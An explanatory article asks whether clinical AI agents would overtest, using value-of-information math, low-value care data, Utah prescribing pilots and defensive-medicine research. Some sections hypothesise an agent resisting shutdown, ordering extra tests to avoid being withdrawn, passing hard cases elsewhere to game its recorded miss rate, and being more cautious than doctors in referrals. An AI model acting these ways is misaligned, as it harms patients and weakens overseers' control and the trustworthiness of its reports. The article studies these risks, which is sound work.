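# Will clinical AI agents overtest? Instrumental subgoals, defensive medicine and low-value care

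## What are overtesting, defensive medicine and instrumental subgoals?

Overtesting means ordering tests that are unlikely, on balance, to benefit the patient. Doctors do it out of habit, to satisfy patients, and sometimes to guard against lawsuits. Defensive medicine is care that a clinician orders or avoids mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit or blame. AI systems can now carry out some steps in a patient's care themselves, which raises the question of whether a system with a broad goal, such as finding out what is wrong with someone, would also overtest, and why.

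A 42-year-old office worker has had lower back pain for four days, since she moved a sofa. In a sensible work-up, the doctor asks about past cancer, fever, weight loss, serious injury, numbness around the groin and trouble passing urine, and checks the strength and reflexes in her legs. If all is normal, the doctor explains that this kind of pain usually settles within weeks, suggests that she keep moving, and asks her to come back if it persists or if anything new appears. An excessive work-up adds a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the spine, a broad panel of blood tests and a referral to a surgeon. Nothing in her story makes it likely that the results would improve her care.

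### Terms for too much care

Low-value care, the broadest term, covers tests and treatments whose expected benefit to the patient does not justify their harms and costs. *Why Reducing Low-Value Care Fails to Bend the Cost Curve* (Kroon, Stadhouders and colleagues, 2023) adds that such care may not reflect what the patient wants. Overtesting covers only tests and excludes the insurer's costs. The MRI is overtesting if the woman herself stands to lose more from it than she gains, counting her time, her worry, her share of the price and the risk of needless follow-up. A scan that is not overtesting could still be low-value care if it offered her a very small benefit at great expense to everyone else.

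Overtreatment is giving treatment that is unlikely to benefit the patient on balance, and it can occur without a scan prompting it. Opioids for acute back pain are a common example. *Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending*, a study of Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65, reports that their use rose from 154 per 1,000 people in 2014 to 182 in 2018.

Suppose the woman has her MRI. If the radiologist reports a suspicious patch in a vertebra and a biopsy finds healthy bone, the result was a false positive, because it suggested a disease she does not have. The edge of the image might instead show a small kidney tumor that is real but growing too slowly ever to trouble her. Finding it is overdiagnosis, because the report is correct but she becomes a cancer patient without any benefit. A second test can reveal a false positive, but no test on her can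 reveal overdiagnosis, since nobody misread anything. Researchers infer it from large groups, for instance when diagnoses of a cancer rise but deaths from it do not fall. If a surgeon then removes her kidney, the overdiagnosis has led to overtreatment. Worn and bulging discs are a milder problem. They are common in people without pain, so the scan may well give her a label that does not explain her symptoms.

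Whether a test was excessive depends on what the doctor could expect before the result came in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people with her symptoms have the scan and one has a spinal tumor that the examination missed. That person will say the scan was worth it, and will be right about their own case. But the doctor couldn't have picked out that patient in advance, and could only choose whether to scan people like this. The other 999 faced delays, false alarms and incidental labels with no benefit. Likewise, if a woman with a history of breast cancer and new weakness in one leg has an MRI, the scan is the right decision even if it turns out clear. This matters for judging AI systems, because scoring them by how often their tests find something counts every overdiagnosis as a success.

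### Choosing Wisely and the scale of the problem

The best-known attempt to write down such judgments is Choosing Wisely, a campaign launched in 2012 by the ABIM Foundation, a charity linked to the certifying board for American internists. Medical societies each drew up a short list of tests and treatments in their own field that doctors and patients should question. The American Academy of Family Physicians listed imaging for low back pain in the first six weeks, except for patients with warning signs such as those the doctor asked about above. Most items likewise name a service and the situation in which it rarely helps. The campaign made the problem widely known, but nine years in, BenefitsPRO (2021) called progress in reducing such care "modest at best".

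Because an item names both a service and a situation, researchers can turn it into a rule for searching insurance claims. *Sources of Low-Value Care Received by Medicare Beneficiaries* applies 40 such rules, drawn from Choosing Wisely and the recommendations of professional societies, to patients of 595 US health systems. Kim and Fendrick (2025) estimated the cost of low-value care in *Projected Savings From Reducing Low-Value Services in Medicare*, using a 5% random sample of Medicare claims from 2018 to 2020. They identified the people for whom each of 47 services would be low-value, counted how many received it, and scaled the result up to all 65.7 million people in the program. They estimated that Medicare spent $3.6 billion a year on this low-value care and patients paid another $0.8 billion, or about $67 per person in total. Four of the five most frequent services were imaging for heel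 pain, headache, fainting and low back pain.

Kim and Fendrick consider their figure conservative. They used strict definitions, for example by not counting a prostate cancer blood test in a man over 70 if he had a family history of the disease. They also left out any care that followed from the first service, and an earlier study they cite found $6 of related care for every dollar spent on low-value prostate tests. The method also relies on claims, which record billing codes but little about the conversations behind them, and a clinic can code a scan for fainting as a scan for a fall. The sample covers only people aged 65 and over in traditional Medicare, so the national total relies on the assumption that everyone else in the program receives similar care. The data also include 2020, when many patients stayed away from clinics because of the pandemic.

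Other estimates differ widely. *Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending* found that 33.6% of people in traditional Medicare received at least one of 32 low-value services in 2018, down from 36.3% in 2014. For 2023, RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2025) gives 37% of Medicare patients and a cost to the federal government of $5.9 billion. An older estimate, repeated by BenefitsPRO, puts the cost across all US health care at $76 billion to $101 billion a year. That is around twenty times Kim and Fendrick's total. Medicare accounts for roughly a fifth of US health spending, so most of the gap must come from what each estimate counts as low-value. Low-value care probably reaches about a third of older Americans in a year, but there seems to be no firm figure for its cost.

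### From advisers to agents

Many health chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can answer questions and use tools. If the woman with back pain describes her symptoms to a chatbot, it can tell her what the guidelines recommend, and she or her doctor decides what to do. A clinical AI agent can itself choose and carry out steps in her care, such as asking questions, ordering tests or proposing treatment. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, writes that, unlike ordinary decision support, these systems plan toward a goal, use tools and adjust each action to the last result. Ardic also notes that most of the evidence so far comes from technical validation and prototypes, and that few studies follow agents in routine care.

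*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides the spectrum from adviser to agent into five levels, which the table applies to the woman with back pain.

| Level | Liu and Liu's name | With the back-pain patient, the system might |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | explain what usually causes back pain |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | recommend for or against an MRI |
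| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | prepare the MRI order for a doctor to approve |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | send the order itself, within fixed limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | run her care for months and revise the plan as results arrive |

The level applies to a particular task in a particular workflow, so one product can advise on diagnosis and act as an agent for refills. The requirement that a person authorize each case ends at A3. Systems below A3 can still contribute to overtesting, since a busy doctor may approve whatever order appears on the screen without checking it, but someone with a license has at least had the chance to refuse.

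### What deployed systems may do in 2026

Utah has the most detailed public record of systems that act above that line. A state office there can agree with the relevant regulator to relax a rule for one company and one product, initially for up to 12 months. The first clinical pilot, Doctronic's, opened in January 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient renews a prescription by paying $4, picking a medicine from a list of about 190 and answering a few questions. Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterward. The system then works alone and calls a clinician when its rules require it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the refill pilots may only renew what a physician has already prescribed,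 and that a physician must order any new medicine or change of dose. A second refill pilot, from Legion Health, has the same limits, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's system to hand the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

People have done much of the work in Utah's Doctronic refill program. Doctors were still reviewing every refill in July, the Associated Press (2026) reported, and 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had by then asked for a halt to the program. Between January and September the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic relays from the Utah broadcaster KUER. In early results from ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to physicians, who judged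 69% of those referrals appropriate. So perhaps three in ten referrals were more cautious than a doctor would have been. Utah deliberately encourages some of this caution by writing its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases.

Since September, adults with mild or moderate acne in one Utah pilot have been able to get first prescriptions for creams and gels through an app from Nolla Health. The app chooses from preapproved treatments and may not prescribe pills. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then issues prescriptions itself for 500 patients, and physicians review them daily after they are issued. Later, physicians review only a weekly sample. The state describes a stricter first stage, with two physicians for each prescription.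 Two more pilots, one for refills and one for pelvic floor exercises, had not begun by early October.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that, outside Utah, the company Certuma worked with Argentina's medical regulator to offer prescriptions through a chatbot. US federal law remains unsettled. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, though the Food and Drug Administration has signaled it does not plan to step in, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

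It is much harder to find public examples of a system that orders laboratory tests or scans, or triages patients (sorts them by urgency), without a clinician's sign-off. Utah's office describes neither task, and its pilots have so far stayed out of emergency and acute care. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, drafted by ALEC, a group that writes model bills for US state legislators, goes further and lists both ordering tests and triage among the functions of clinical AI.

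So for now, the agents with the most freedom have little opportunity to overtest. They are more likely to test too little. Some medicines on Doctronic's list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, call for regular blood tests. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who point out that public documents do not show that the system can see a patient's laboratory results. The worry about overtesting applies to agents with wider responsibilities, which developers have so far tried mostly in simulations.

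### Instrumental subgoals, and three separate claims

An instrumental subgoal is something an agent pursues only because it helps to reach another goal. For example, someone who wants to visit a friend abroad applies for a passport. The best-known early statement of the idea for AI is *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. It argued that advanced systems with very different goals would share certain tendencies, such as acquiring resources and protecting themselves, unless their designers took care to prevent it. Even a robot built only to play chess would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this pattern instrumental convergence. He argued that a wide range of agents would probably pursue the same few intermediate aims, because those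 aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals. Both writers were reasoning about goal-directed agents in general, not about medicine, and had no experiments to draw on.

An agent trying to find out what is wrong with the woman needs information, and tests supply it. This is as innocent as the doctor's question about numbness, which serves the same purpose. The difficulty lies in the agent's objective, which is what its instructions or training direct it to achieve and avoid. If the objective rewards a diagnosis but doesn't penalize scans, the MRI looks worth ordering whenever it might reveal anything at all.

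Suppose such an agent does order the MRI, for her and for most patients like her. People who discuss the case tend to treat three separate claims as one. The first is that the agent orders too many tests. This is a claim about behavior, so anyone can check it against guidelines or expected benefit without a theory of how the agent works internally.

The claim that the agent orders the scan as a means to its goal needs separate evidence, because the same orders could have other causes. The agent could be imitating doctors who overtest, since an LLM learns from text about them, or it could have been trained with human raters who preferred answers that looked thorough. One way to investigate is to charge the agent for each test and see whether it orders fewer. A drop would not settle the question, since a model that merely follows instructions well would also order fewer tests when told that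 they are expensive.

The claim that the agent orders the scan to protect itself, as a defensive doctor does, requires much more to be true. The doctor has a career and a reputation to lose. The agent would need some equivalent, such as replacement by another model after a missed tumor, and would have to act on it. An experimenter could test for this by keeping the patient's details fixed and changing only who takes the blame for a mistake. An agent can order far too many tests purely for the sake of the diagnosis, with no stake in its own survival. The comparison with defensive medicine is tempting because self-protection appears on both Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists.

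The remedy depends on why the agent overtests. Penalizing tests in the objective should help if the agent orders them to achieve its goal, but an agent that has learned doctors' habits needs better training examples. Changing the rules on blame would do little in either case.

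## Why would an agent with a health goal order tests the patient does not need?

An agent could overtest without copying any doctor's habits and without anything to fear from a lawsuit. It would only need to find tests useful and have no reason to stop ordering them. The argument has four premises:

1. Information helps with almost any health goal.
2. The agent can order tests.
3. The burdens of testing are missing from its objective, or count for too little in it.
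4. The agent plans well enough to act on this.

If all four hold, the agent keeps ordering tests after the patient has stopped benefiting from them. The argument doesn't establish whether this affects a few borderline cases or most of its patients, so it helps to estimate how many extra tests the agent would order.

### What a test is worth

Take an invented disease. Treating someone who has it gains that person 10 units of health, and treating someone who does not have it costs them 1 unit, through side effects. Leaving people alone counts as zero. If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains 10p on average and loses 1 × (1 − p). The gain equals the loss at the treatment threshold:

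treatment threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9.1%

Above that probability, treating is better than not treating. *The threshold model revisited* builds the same rule from four outcomes: sick and treated, sick and untreated, well and treated, well and untreated. The benefit is how much better off treatment leaves a sick patient, and the harm is how much worse off it leaves a well one. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* uses the same ratio but adds the price of treatment to the harm and subtracts it from the benefit, which raises the threshold.

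Suppose a test is now available that detects 90% of people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of people who don't (its specificity). If 10,000 people take it and 200 of them (2%) are sick, the test is positive for 180 of the sick and for 490 of the 9,800 who are well. About 27% of those with a positive result have the disease, far above the threshold, so it makes sense to treat them. Treating them gains 1,800 units and loses 490, for a net gain of 1,310 units, or 0.131 per person tested. Without the test, the best policy is to treat nobody, which is worth zero. The value of information is the difference between the best expected outcome with the result and the best without it, which here is 0.131 units per person before subtracting any cost of the test itself.

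In a second group of 10,000, which includes patients like the office worker with back pain, only 0.2% have the disease. The test detects 18 of the 20 sick people but also flags 499 healthy ones, so only 3.5% of the positive results are correct. That is below the threshold, so a doctor who reasons well treats nobody, whatever the result. The test has no value because it can't change the decision. If the clinic treats everyone who tests positive, it gains 180 units and loses 499, leaving the average person tested 0.032 units worse off.

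Somewhere between these two groups the test starts to be useful. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out where in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derives one threshold for starting to test and another for treating without a test. Medical Algorithms' *testing and test treatment thresholds* gives the formulas for a test that does no direct harm:

testing threshold = (1 − specificity) × harm ÷ [(1 − specificity) × harm + sensitivity × benefit] = 0.05 ÷ 9.05, or about 0.55%

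test-treatment threshold = specificity × harm ÷ [specificity × harm + (1 − sensitivity) × benefit] = 0.95 ÷ 1.95, or about 48.7%

If the probability of disease is below 0.55% before the test, even a positive result would not justify treatment. If it is above 48.7%, the doctor should treat without testing, because even a negative result would leave the disease likely enough to treat. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that both limits are the original treatment threshold adjusted for how far each result shifts the odds of disease. A positive result on this test multiplies the odds by 18, and a negative one divides them by 9.5. If the test's time and discomfort harm the patient by 0.05 units, testing is useful only between 1.1% and 46.2%.

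### Good's theorem

In both groups the test was worth zero or more as long as people made good decisions afterward. The statistician I. J. Good proved the general case in 1967, showing that free information never has negative expected value for an ideal decision maker. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms found a version of the idea in notes that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and another in a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage.

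The proof is short. Someone who decides now has to choose one action to cover every result the test might have given. Someone who waits can choose the best action for each result separately:

average over results of [value of the best action for that result] ≥ value of the best single action, averaged over results

The left side can't be smaller, because a person who waits can still take the same action whatever the result. It is larger whenever some possible result would change the decision. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves the equivalent for agents that act over many steps, provided they act optimally from then on.

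The word "ideal" covers several assumptions, most of which are hard to meet in medicine. The information must be free, meaning that the same actions with the same consequences are available before and after getting it. Getting it must also not change the thing being tested. Skyrms gives the example of a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. Similarly, a biopsy can cause bleeding, and an infection can spread during a two-day wait for a result. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that the guarantee does not hold in games between agents, where one party's action can change how likely the relevant facts are.

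The decision maker must also be certain of revising each probability exactly as planned and then choosing the best action. The decision maker must be the same throughout. Neth notes in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good himself showed in 1974 that the argument fails when one person decides whether someone else should learn more before choosing. A clinical AI agent that orders a scan and passes the report to a busy clinic is in that position.

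Good's theorem also doesn't establish that an agent will overtest, because it guarantees only that free information is worth at least zero. In the 0.2% group, an agent that acts well on results gains nothing from the test, so it would be indifferent to ordering it if its objective included no penalty for testing. But real tests bear on many conditions at once, which could give the agent a reason to order them. A blood panel nearly always has some tiny chance of changing a decision, and without a penalty for testing, that chance is enough for the agent to order the panel.

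### Can information harm, or only the decisions people make on it?

Doctors who advise against testing healthy people often argue that the results do harm. The blogger Dynomight disputed this in *The madness of reduced medical diagnostics*, which commenters on the forum LessWrong then debated. Those who agreed with the essay relied on the theorem, arguing that a good decision maker gives an unreliable test little weight, so it is worth less than a reliable one but not less than zero. In their view, if patients end up worse off after a free test, somebody acted badly on the result, and the solution is to make better decisions. One commenter planned to keep having tests, ask doctors how common the disease is among similar patients, and refuse any treatment that the answer didn't support. The blogger ostrowr similarly argues that a positive screen never requires a biopsy by itself, because that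 decision depends on everything else known about the person, and that a scan taken now may also be useful for later decisions.

The main critic in the thread replied that nobody can tell which positives are false. If surgeons operate because a scan showed a mass, the scan's errors lead directly to operations. If they insist on symptoms first, scanning someone without symptoms changes nothing, so there is no reason to order the scan. Both cases match the 0.2% group, where the test loses 0.032 units if the clinic treats every positive and is worth nothing if it treats none. The critic also said that weighing each extra measurement takes effort. The other side answered that this effort is a burden of using information and does not make the information itself harmful. The critic objected that doctors have to make decisions in a world where such burdens exist.

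In *Body Scanning and Philosophy*, Mandrola shows that false alarms are common even with a good test. If 1% of people have a disease and the test for it is 90% sensitive and 90% specific, Mandrola calculates that only about 9 in 100 positive results are correct (the exact figure is slightly over 8). Mandrola also describes a patient whose heart scan happened to show a spot on the lung. The spot was not cancer, but the patient nearly died during the biopsy.

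Neth shows that a perfectly rational person can refuse free information if there is some chance of misreading it later, so the critics' argument doesn't require doctors to be irrational. In one of Neth's examples, Ann can watch one toss of a coin of unknown bias before betting on the next. The first toss is useful evidence, but Ann might overreact to it and make a reckless bet. If the chance of overreacting is more than one in seven, Ann does better not to watch. A test in the 0.2% group is a clearer case, because it has no benefit to weigh against that risk. Neth's medical example is a blood marker that has risen since the last test but is still normal, which can lead to an unnecessary follow-up test. Neth adds that AI agents can malfunction too, so they should not be certain of their own future reasoning either.

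The value of a test can depend on whether its result may be ignored. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) examines very cautious decision makers, who judge each option by its worst case across a range of probabilities. For them, free information can have negative value if they must act on it, but not if they may ignore it. Many clinics require staff to follow up an abnormal result.

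But ignoring results can also harm patients. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to estimate this harm in Astral Codex Ten's *Should People Avoid Whole-Body Screening Info?*, using rough figures for 1,000 apparently healthy people who each have one whole-body MRI. In his estimate, about 300 have mildly worrying findings and 20 have alarming ones that lead to an immediate biopsy. Eight people live longer or healthier lives as a result, four from each group. Ignoring every mild finding would spare 300 people a round of appointments but lose half the benefit.

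The theorem's defenders are right about someone who controls what happens after the result. But someone who only decides whether to order the test has to take the likely reaction to the result as given, just like the test's specificity. If the clinic treats a quarter of the positives in the 0.2% group, ordering the test leaves the average patient 0.008 units worse off, even if a better clinic would have treated none. Even the commenter who defended the theorem most firmly accepted that free information can be quite harmful when lawsuits and several parties with different goals are involved. So an agent that calculates a test's value by assuming ideal decisions afterward will order too many tests, even if its objective is flawless.

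### Does information help with almost any goal?

Good's theorem takes the goal as given. The first premise, that information helps with almost any health goal, is broader. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney proves something close to this for goals in general.

Tarsney models an agent that moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events toward a final outcome. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, a set of probabilities over the possible final outcomes. Tarsney defines an agent as having more power when it has a larger set of lotteries to choose from. To represent ignorance about the agent's goal, Tarsney draws its preferences at random, favoring no outcome in advance and ruling out only complete indifference. The agent always maximizes expected utility, and its preferences stay fixed.

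Under Proposition 1, if one of two options offers every lottery that the other does and some more, an agent with random preferences is more likely to choose the larger set. Under Proposition 2, the agent is certain to choose the larger set if it extends the smaller one in every direction. Free information fits this pattern because an agent that learns something can still do whatever it would have done in ignorance, so its set of lotteries can only stay the same or grow. Tarsney concludes that gathering information is a convergent instrumental goal in Bostrom's sense. Agents may even give something up or take some risk to reach the larger set.

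The result is weaker when tests burden the patient. A scan takes up the patient's afternoon, so ordering it removes one lottery and adds others, and neither the set available with the scan nor the set available without it contains the other. Tarsney accepts that nearly all real choices are like this. Proposition 5 shows that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do. The theory therefore makes no prediction about an ordinary test with ordinary burdens. It applies again if the agent's objective ignores the burdens, because the lost afternoon then makes no difference to the agent.

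Health agents don't have random goals, and Tarsney does not claim that real systems do. Rewording the goal is still unlikely to remove the incentive to gather information, but it can change which tests the agent has reason to order, sometimes in a surprising direction.

Suppose an agent's goal is to find out what is wrong, and its score depends only on whether its final answer is correct. In the 2% group, a positive result still leaves the disease less likely than not. The agent's best answer is "no disease" either way, so it has no reason to order a test that would gain the patient 0.131 units. For a patient with a 60% probability of disease, the same agent does order the test, because a negative result would change its answer, even though that patient should start treatment without it. If the score rewarded every reduction in uncertainty, any informative test would raise the agent's expected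 score, whatever the probability of disease. So the first premise is true of most health goals, but "find out what is wrong" produces overtesting or undertesting depending on how the designers score the answer.

### What the objective leaves out

The third premise is weaker for a broad goal than for a narrow one. An agent told to keep a patient healthy has a reason to avoid radiation, bleeding after a biopsy and needless surgery, because they harm health. It is most likely to ignore burdens that aren't obviously medical, such as cost, time and worry. An agent told only to find a diagnosis may have no reason to count any of these burdens.

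Alexander estimates that scanning 1,000 people gains 32 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, each equal to one year in full health) and loses about 5 through anxiety, side effects and biopsies. An agent that counted only health would recommend the scan to everyone. But the program also takes 6,200 hours of patients' time and $2.7 million. With those included, each QALY costs about $108,000, close to the $100,000 that economists often treat as the limit for good value. Alexander warns that any of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten. The estimate also assumes that doctors can tell dangerous cancers from harmless ones, and that people stay calm when they hear they have a harmless one.

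In the invented example, leaving out the burdens has a modest effect on any one patient. If the test burdens the patient by 0.05 units and the agent ignores this, it wrongly tests people whose probability of disease is between 0.55% and 1.1%. Someone at 1% loses about 0.01 units. Many such tests could still add up to a lot of waste.

Giving too much weight to a missed disease does more damage. Suppose the agent values the benefit of treating a sick person at 50 units, five times the true figure. Its treatment threshold then falls from 9.1% to about 2%. In the group where 0.2% have the disease, 3.5% of those who test positive are sick, which is above the new threshold, so the agent treats them all. It calculates that testing gains 0.040 units per person, but the average patient actually loses 0.032. The agent's reasoning is correct, so the harm comes from its wrong objective.

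The same mistake makes the agent skip some useful tests. Once the probability of disease reaches 16%, it treats without testing, although testing benefits patients up to a probability of 48.7%. A designer who looked only at the number of tests might therefore miss the skipped ones. The table gives the range of probabilities in which each version of the objective favors testing.

| What the objective counts | Orders the test when the probability of disease is |
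|---|---|
| The patient's true gains and losses, harmless test | 0.55% to 48.7% |
| The same, with a test that costs the patient 0.05 units | 1.1% to 46.2% |
| A missed disease five times too heavily, harmless test | 0.11% to 16.0% |
| Only whether the final diagnosis is right | 5.3% to 90.5% |

### Access and planning

The premise that the agent can order tests is currently false for nearly every deployed system with a public record, including those in Utah. It is true in simulations, where developers can let an agent request anything. It would also be partly true of a system that drafts orders for approval, if doctors usually sign them.

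The planning premise is easy to meet in the invented example because the arithmetic is simple. Getting the inputs right is harder. Suppose an agent has the right objective but estimates a patient's probability of disease at 2% when it is actually 0.2%. It expects a gain of 0.131 units, orders the test, treats any positive result, and leaves patients like this 0.032 units worse off on average. To an outside observer, its orders would look the same as those of an agent that overweights missed disease. Better planning would help the agent with the wrong estimate, since it should bring better estimates, but it would not help an agent with the wrong objective and might make things worse by finding more tests that raise that agent's score.

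An agent may care about its own actions as well as their results. Tarsney considers agents with a built-in dislike of seeking power and concludes that no goal would then be certain to attract every agent. Similarly, a model that learned in training to avoid unnecessary orders might decline a test even when ordering it had the higher expected value. Experiments on agents that order tests one at a time could show whether real agents gather too much information.

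### Two other candidate subgoals

Information is the most obvious instrumental subgoal for a health agent, but the same reasoning suggests two others. Both are conjectural, and each would lead to behavior that a badly weighted final goal would not.

If an operator withdraws any model with too many recorded missed diagnoses, an agent might order extra tests to avoid being withdrawn, since it could then no longer pursue its health goal. Pressure to reduce missed diagnoses can hurt patients even when everyone means well. *Applications of machine learning to undifferentiated chest pain in the emergency department* cites an estimate that trying to miss fewer than 2% of cases among patients with suspected cardiac chest pain may do more harm than good because of the extra investigation.

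An agent that gives missed disease five times its proper weight tries to avoid every miss, including those that nobody will ever discover. An agent that tries to avoid only recorded misses would order fewer tests for a patient who is about to move abroad, and it might refer a difficult case elsewhere so that any miss counted against another service. If the designers wrote the recorded miss rate into the objective, avoiding recorded misses would be a final goal and not a subgoal, and the agent would keep avoiding them even if they had no consequences for it.

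An agent might also order repeat tests and follow-up visits to keep the patient under observation. Tarsney lists keeping one's options open among the proposed convergent goals, and an agent told to keep someone healthy cannot help a patient who has stopped coming to appointments.

An agent that wants to keep the patient under observation behaves differently after a negative test from one with a badly weighted goal. In the 2% group, a negative test lowers the probability of disease to 0.21%, and an agent with the right objective stops there. An agent that gives missed disease five times the right weight has a testing threshold of 0.11%, so it repeats the test once. If the two tests' errors are independent, a second negative lowers the probability to 0.02%, and this agent stops too. The agent that wants to keep the patient under observation has no such stopping point. Some rechecking is reasonable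 because people develop new diseases, but this agent would book appointments more often than the rate of new disease could justify.

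## Does fear of lawsuits make doctors test more, and can it affect AI agents?

An agent that ordered tests to keep missed diagnoses off its record would behave much like a doctor who fears lawsuits. Doctors in the United States have more to fear from omitting a test than from ordering an unnecessary one. According to *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a patient suing for malpractice must prove that the doctor had a duty to care for them, fell below professional standards, and so caused an injury for which a court can award damages.

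If the office worker with back pain has a spinal tumor and nobody scanned her in time, she can base a lawsuit on a specific doctor, date and missing scan. If she instead has an unnecessary scan that leads to a biopsy and a month of anxiety, her case is much weaker. Many doctors would have ordered the same scan, so it is hard to call the order substandard. Most patients in her position also lose only some time, money or sleep, which is too little to interest a lawyer.

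Claims records fit this picture. Diagnostic errors feature in 71.3% of malpractice claims in radiology and 27.6% of those in other specialties, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* reports that a missed heart attack or related condition brings an average payout of $2.3 million, the highest for any complaint in emergency care. Patients sometimes sue over a test itself. The American College of Cardiology's *Medical Professional Liability Claims Associated With Stress Testing* (2024) describes 524 closed claims against cardiologists, of which 14 concerned stress tests. Seven of those alleged injuries on the treadmill, three concerned a drug used in place of exercise, and four concerned follow-up and management. Needless testing is not among the categories.

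Liability therefore penalizes doctors for one kind of error, missing a disease. A doctor who fears a lawsuit is like the agent that gave missed disease five times its proper weight, and would be expected to test more people who are probably well and start treatment sooner in people who are probably ill. Researchers call this extra care positive defensive medicine, and they call avoiding risky patients or procedures negative defensive medicine.

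### What doctors report

In May 2003, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many lawsuits, at a time when malpractice insurance in the state was expensive and hard to get. Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits* reports that 93% of the 824 doctors who replied (65% of those asked) said they practiced defensive medicine. Among those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% had used imaging that the patient did not clinically need. In the previous three years, 42% had also restricted their practice, for example by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients with complex problems.

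Doctors in other countries give similar answers. In *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*, 84.4% of 211 doctors reported defensive practices, although only 30.8% knew the term. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a survey of emergency doctors in Türkiye, cites a meta-analysis that estimated the worldwide share of doctors reporting such practices at about three-quarters.

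These surveys show that doctors believe lawsuits affect what they order, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because a doctor who orders one defensive scan a year and a doctor who orders one every shift both answer yes. The Jordanian doctors averaged only 2.1 on a five-point scale of intensity. Doctors may also attribute tests they would have ordered anyway to fear of lawsuits, especially while their profession is campaigning for new malpractice laws.

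Estimates are lower when doctors are asked about individual orders. Relias Media's *Study assesses cost of the overuse of medical tests and procedures* describes research in which 36 hospital doctors rated how defensive each of their own orders was, covering 4,215 orders for 769 patients. They rated 28% of the orders as at least partly defensive. The defensive portion made up 13% of the cost, and completely defensive orders made up 2.9% of the cost, mostly through extra days in hospital. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the definition. *Physician spending and subsequent risk of malpractice claims* counts only care that doctors provide solely to reduce the threat of liability, which corresponds to the 2.9%.

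National cost estimates also differ. Michelle Mello and colleagues put the cost of the US medical liability system at $55.6 billion in 2008, or 2.4% of health spending, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Medical liability costs in U.S. pegged at 2.4 percent of annual health* (2010). Defensive medicine accounted for $45.6 billion of that, about 2% of all health spending. *Malpractice claim fears and the costs of treating Medicare patients* estimates 8% to 20% of Medicare costs by relating doctors' fears to the cost of treating their patients. The 20% figure is for a scenario in which doctors have no malpractice concerns at all. The method also can't separate the effect of fear from the effects of things that may accompany it, such as sicker patients or a more cautious temperament. Most of the added cost came from hospital admissions and the care that followed them, so even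 a correct estimate would be little evidence about testing.

Doctors may be right that spending protects them from malpractice claims. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine ‘Work’?* reports on research by Anupam Jena and colleagues, who linked 18.4 million hospital admissions in Florida from 2000 to 2009 to the malpractice histories of 24,637 doctors. In six of seven specialties, doctors who spent more faced fewer claims. Among internists, the fifth who spent least (about $19,000 per admission) had a 1.5% chance of an alleged malpractice incident the following year, compared with 0.3% for the fifth who spent most (about $39,000). If spending caused the whole difference, about 83 internists would have to move from the lowest-spending group to the highest for a year to prevent one allegation. The researchers adjusted for case mix, but they could not tell whether the extra care prevented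 errors, impressed lawyers or had no effect of its own. They also had no record of why doctors ordered it.

Regional comparisons have the same weakness, because places with many lawsuits may differ in other ways that lead to more admissions. *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* (Quinn, Chung and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 519,724 emergency visits for fainting. Hospitals admitted 19% of the lower-risk patients, and the admission rate was 7 percentage points higher for each additional malpractice claim per 100,000 people.

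### When states change the law

US states have repeatedly made malpractice suits harder to win or less lucrative. Many cap non-economic damages, the part of an award that compensates for pain and suffering. Researchers compare changes in care in states that passed such a law with changes over the same years in states that did not. The difference is the effect of the law if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

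An early study, Kessler and McClellan's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), examined older Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Laws that directly reduced liability lowered spending on these patients by 5% to 9%, without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. The health outcomes matter as much as the savings, because worse outcomes would have meant that lawsuits had been prompting useful care.

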